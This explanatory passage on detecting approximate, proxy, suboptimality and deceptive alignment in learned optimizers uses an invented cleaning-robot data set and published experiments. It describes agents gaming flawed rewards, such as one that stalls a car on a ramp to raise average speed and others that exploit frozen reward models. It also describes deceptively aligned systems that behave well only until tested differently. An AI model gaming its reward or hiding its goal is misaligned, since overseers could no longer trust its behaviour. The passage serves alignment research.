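A network may become less competent when it runs for longer than it ever did in training. The tester can check for this with tasks on which the true goal and any suspected wrong goal favour the same plan. If the network is still competent, the system should do at least as well on these tasks with a larger budget. The tester can also check how the system itself scores the outcome it brings about. If that score falls as the budget rises, as it did on plate-slide, a wrong goal cannot fully explain the failure.

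### Reading an invented data set

The numbers in this table are invented. Engineers take the cleaning robot that slightly overrates dark carpet and test it in the same 200 carpeted rooms at four search budgets. They measure how clean each room actually gets, from 0 to 100. The improved scorer has half the error on dark carpet and is otherwise identical. The last column gives results in rooms with bare floors, where the error should not matter.

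| Plans searched | Perfect scorer | Learned scorer | Improved scorer | Shortfall, learned | Shortfall, improved | Learned scorer, bare floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 | 1 | 62 |
| 100 | 70 | 65 | 68 | 5 | 2 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 66 | 73 | 10 | 3 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 61 | 74 | 18 | 5 | 80 |

With the perfect scorer, results improve with every increase in budget, so the search procedure is not causing the problem. The robot also keeps improving on bare floors, so it is still competent. With the learned scorer, carpeted rooms get cleaner as the budget rises to 1,000 plans and dirtier beyond that, while the shortfall grows with every increase.

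Halving the error reduces the shortfall at every budget, and reduces it most at the largest budget. The improved scorer beats the learned one by 1, 3, 7 and 13 points as the budget grows. This comparison does not require a perfect scorer, so it is useful when nobody can build one, but it still requires measuring true cleanliness.

If each average has an independent standard error of 1 point, the advantage at 10 plans could easily be chance. The advantage's growth from 1 to 13 points is calculated from four averages, so its standard error is 2 points, and the 12-point growth is six times that size. These results would show that an error in the robot's goal does more harm as the robot searches harder, provided that its predictions are accurate and its scores are not noisy.

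Other results would have changed the verdict:

- If the perfect scorer had fallen to 63 at 10,000 plans, the shortfall there would have been only 2, and the search procedure would explain most of the decline.
- If the improved scorer had done no better than the learned one, either the correction missed the errors that the search exploits or the robot was mispredicting the results of its plans.
- If the result on bare floors had fallen from 62 to 40, the robot would have lost competence, and the carpeted rooms would reveal little about its goal.

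### What each kind of pseudo-alignment predicts

A shortfall that remains after all these controls suggests that the system's goal is wrong, but approximate alignment is only one way a goal can be wrong.

| Kind | Shortfall as the budget rises | What the chosen plans have in common | Effect of representing the base objective more accurately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Stays near zero | High true value | Little, since there is little to correct |
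| Approximate alignment | Grows, steadily or abruptly | Whatever the representation gets wrong, possibly several unrelated things | Shrinks the shortfall |
| Proxy alignment | Grows once the search finds ways to raise the proxy without the goal | A large amount of one quantity that someone can name | Little, if the system still ranks plans by the proxy |
| Suboptimality alignment | Small until a new strategy or a corrected belief comes within reach, then jumps | The new strategy | Little, if the system still ranks plans by its own, different objective |
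| Deceptive alignment | May stay near zero for as long as the system behaves as it did in training | High true value, until the behaviour changes | Hard to predict |

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) shows agents diverging from the true goal towards a proxy that can be named. The researchers trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and the video game Riverraid. In one traffic task, the true goal was short commutes, but the agents were rewarded for high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto a busy highway. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp so that the cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the car on the ramp was stuck.

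The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly. A sudden change is weak evidence for suboptimality alignment, because a proxy can also produce one. A small, rare error in an otherwise accurate scorer can too, as in the example where the scorer overrates one option in a thousand.

Four of the nine flawed rewards included all the right considerations but gave one of them too little weight, so they come closest to approximate alignment. The true reward fell in one of these four cases and in four of the other five. Near misses may be less dangerous than proxies, though nine cases chosen by the researchers can't establish this. In Riverraid, a near miss that had seemed harmless also lowered the true reward when the agent trained for long enough. These experiments changed the base objective and trained new agents at each level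 of capability, so they don't meet the conditions of the test.

Having a robot choose between finished outcomes, with nothing left to predict, would help to identify suboptimality alignment. The robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist would pick an empty crater over a clean room. An approximately aligned robot would choose correctly between nearly all pairs of outcomes and make mistakes only where its representation of the goal is wrong.

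Separating approximate from proxy alignment is harder. "Overrates dark carpet" names a quantity just as "collects dust" does, so having a name is a matter of degree. The test also can't detect a proxy in situations where the proxy and the goal never diverge. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp, and it always works. A system whose goal is to press the button behaves identically to one whose goal is to turn on the lamp. Both would have a shortfall of zero at every budget until someone tested them with a broken button.

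The two kinds differ in where the error comes from, so the tester has to vary network size and training data separately. If the error exists because the network is too small to represent the goal, a larger network trained on the same data should have less of it. If the training data never separated the goal from a proxy, a larger network may learn the same proxy, and only new data, such as rooms with broken buttons, would correct it. This comparison is cleanest with hand-written search, because in a network that learned to search, extra capacity could also change how hard it searches.

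A shortfall that grows steadily but shrinks with a better representation counts against robust alignment and makes suboptimality alignment less likely. This pattern alone can't establish approximate alignment, because a close proxy could also produce it. It also can't rule out deceptive alignment, because the system might behave differently outside the test.

### Plotting learned reward against true reward

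Plotting one objective against another shows more directly how well they match. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained reward models on comparisons between short clips of video games, then used the models to train agents. Because the games have scores, the researchers could plot the learned reward for a stretch of play against the true reward. They count a reward model as fully aligned if all the points lie on a straight line.

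Hubinger and colleagues suggest building on this plot to measure how well a mesa-optimizer is aligned. Their standard is a monotonic relationship, in which a higher true reward always goes with a higher learned reward. That is enough if the system only ranks finished outcomes, but not if it adds up rewards over time. Suppose the learned reward is the square of the true reward. Three steps with a true reward of 1 each total 3, which is better than a single step with a true reward of 2.5. But the three steps also have a total learned reward of 3, while the single step has a learned reward of 6.25, so the learned reward ranks the worse option higher.

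The length of play also matters. Ibarz and colleagues plotted stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and generally found a better match over the longer ones. In the game Q\*bert, a model trained on human comparisons missed small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the player had covered one tile or two, but these errors hardly mattered over 1,000 steps. A planner that looks only a short way ahead could still act on them.

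The plot can also show that a reward model fits well even when its training loss is high. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the lowest possible value because the model could not distinguish very similar clips. Yet its rewards lined up well with the true ones, and the agent played well.

However, a reward model with a good plot could still fail under further optimization. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents that had trained alongside a reward model, and their game scores collapsed even as the learned reward rose. During the original training, new labels could correct the reward model once an exploit became common, but the frozen model received no new labels. The plots covered only the play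 of agents from the original training, so errors that the new agents would find could be absent from them.

A test of approximate alignment should therefore plot the true reward of the options the search selects against their learned reward, with a separate plot for each search budget. If the system is approximately aligned, the points should lie close to a line at small budgets. At larger budgets, more of them should have high learned reward and low true reward. If the points stay close to the line but the system performs badly, it is failing to maximize its own objective, so the cause is more likely a loss of competence.

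### Two obstacles in large models

The true value of a large language model's answer is often unknown. Hägele and colleagues could measure systematic error on multiple-choice questions and software repairs because these have right answers or tests. They had no such target for open-ended answers to safety questions, so they measured only how much those answers varied.

Even a known target may be the wrong one for this purpose. Hägele and colleagues divide systematic error into two parts:

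$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The mesa part is the model's average deviation from its training objective, and the specification part is the deviation of that objective from what the developers intended. Approximate alignment concerns only the mesa part. A test against people's real wishes measures both parts combined, and they could reinforce each other or partly cancel out.

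The Atari experiments contain an example of this confusion. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human annotator marked deaths as bad, although the game's score does not penalize them, and the resulting agent was passive. The reward model was misaligned with the game's score, partly because the annotator had a different goal and partly because of random labelling mistakes, which occurred at a rate of 5 to 10% in the human experiments.

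The amount of search inside a large model is just as hard to establish. Hägele and colleagues point out that developers of leading commercial models have not published how their reasoning budgets work. A model might use a larger budget to compare more plans, or to check its steps and backtrack from mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think checking and backtracking probably explain why larger budgets made most models' errors slightly more consistent. If a shortfall stays flat as the budget rises, the goal may be accurate, or the extra time may not have gone into search. Tasks with checkable answers can show whether a larger budget improves performance, but not whether the improvement came from comparing more plans.

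An experimenter can set a known search budget by having the model write $n$ plans, rate each one, and carry out the plan with the highest rating. The experimenter can then see the number of options and their scores, and can apply all the controls for hand-written search. But the standard a model uses when asked to rate plans may differ from the one it uses when it plans unprompted, so accurate ratings would not rule out an error in its mesa-objective.
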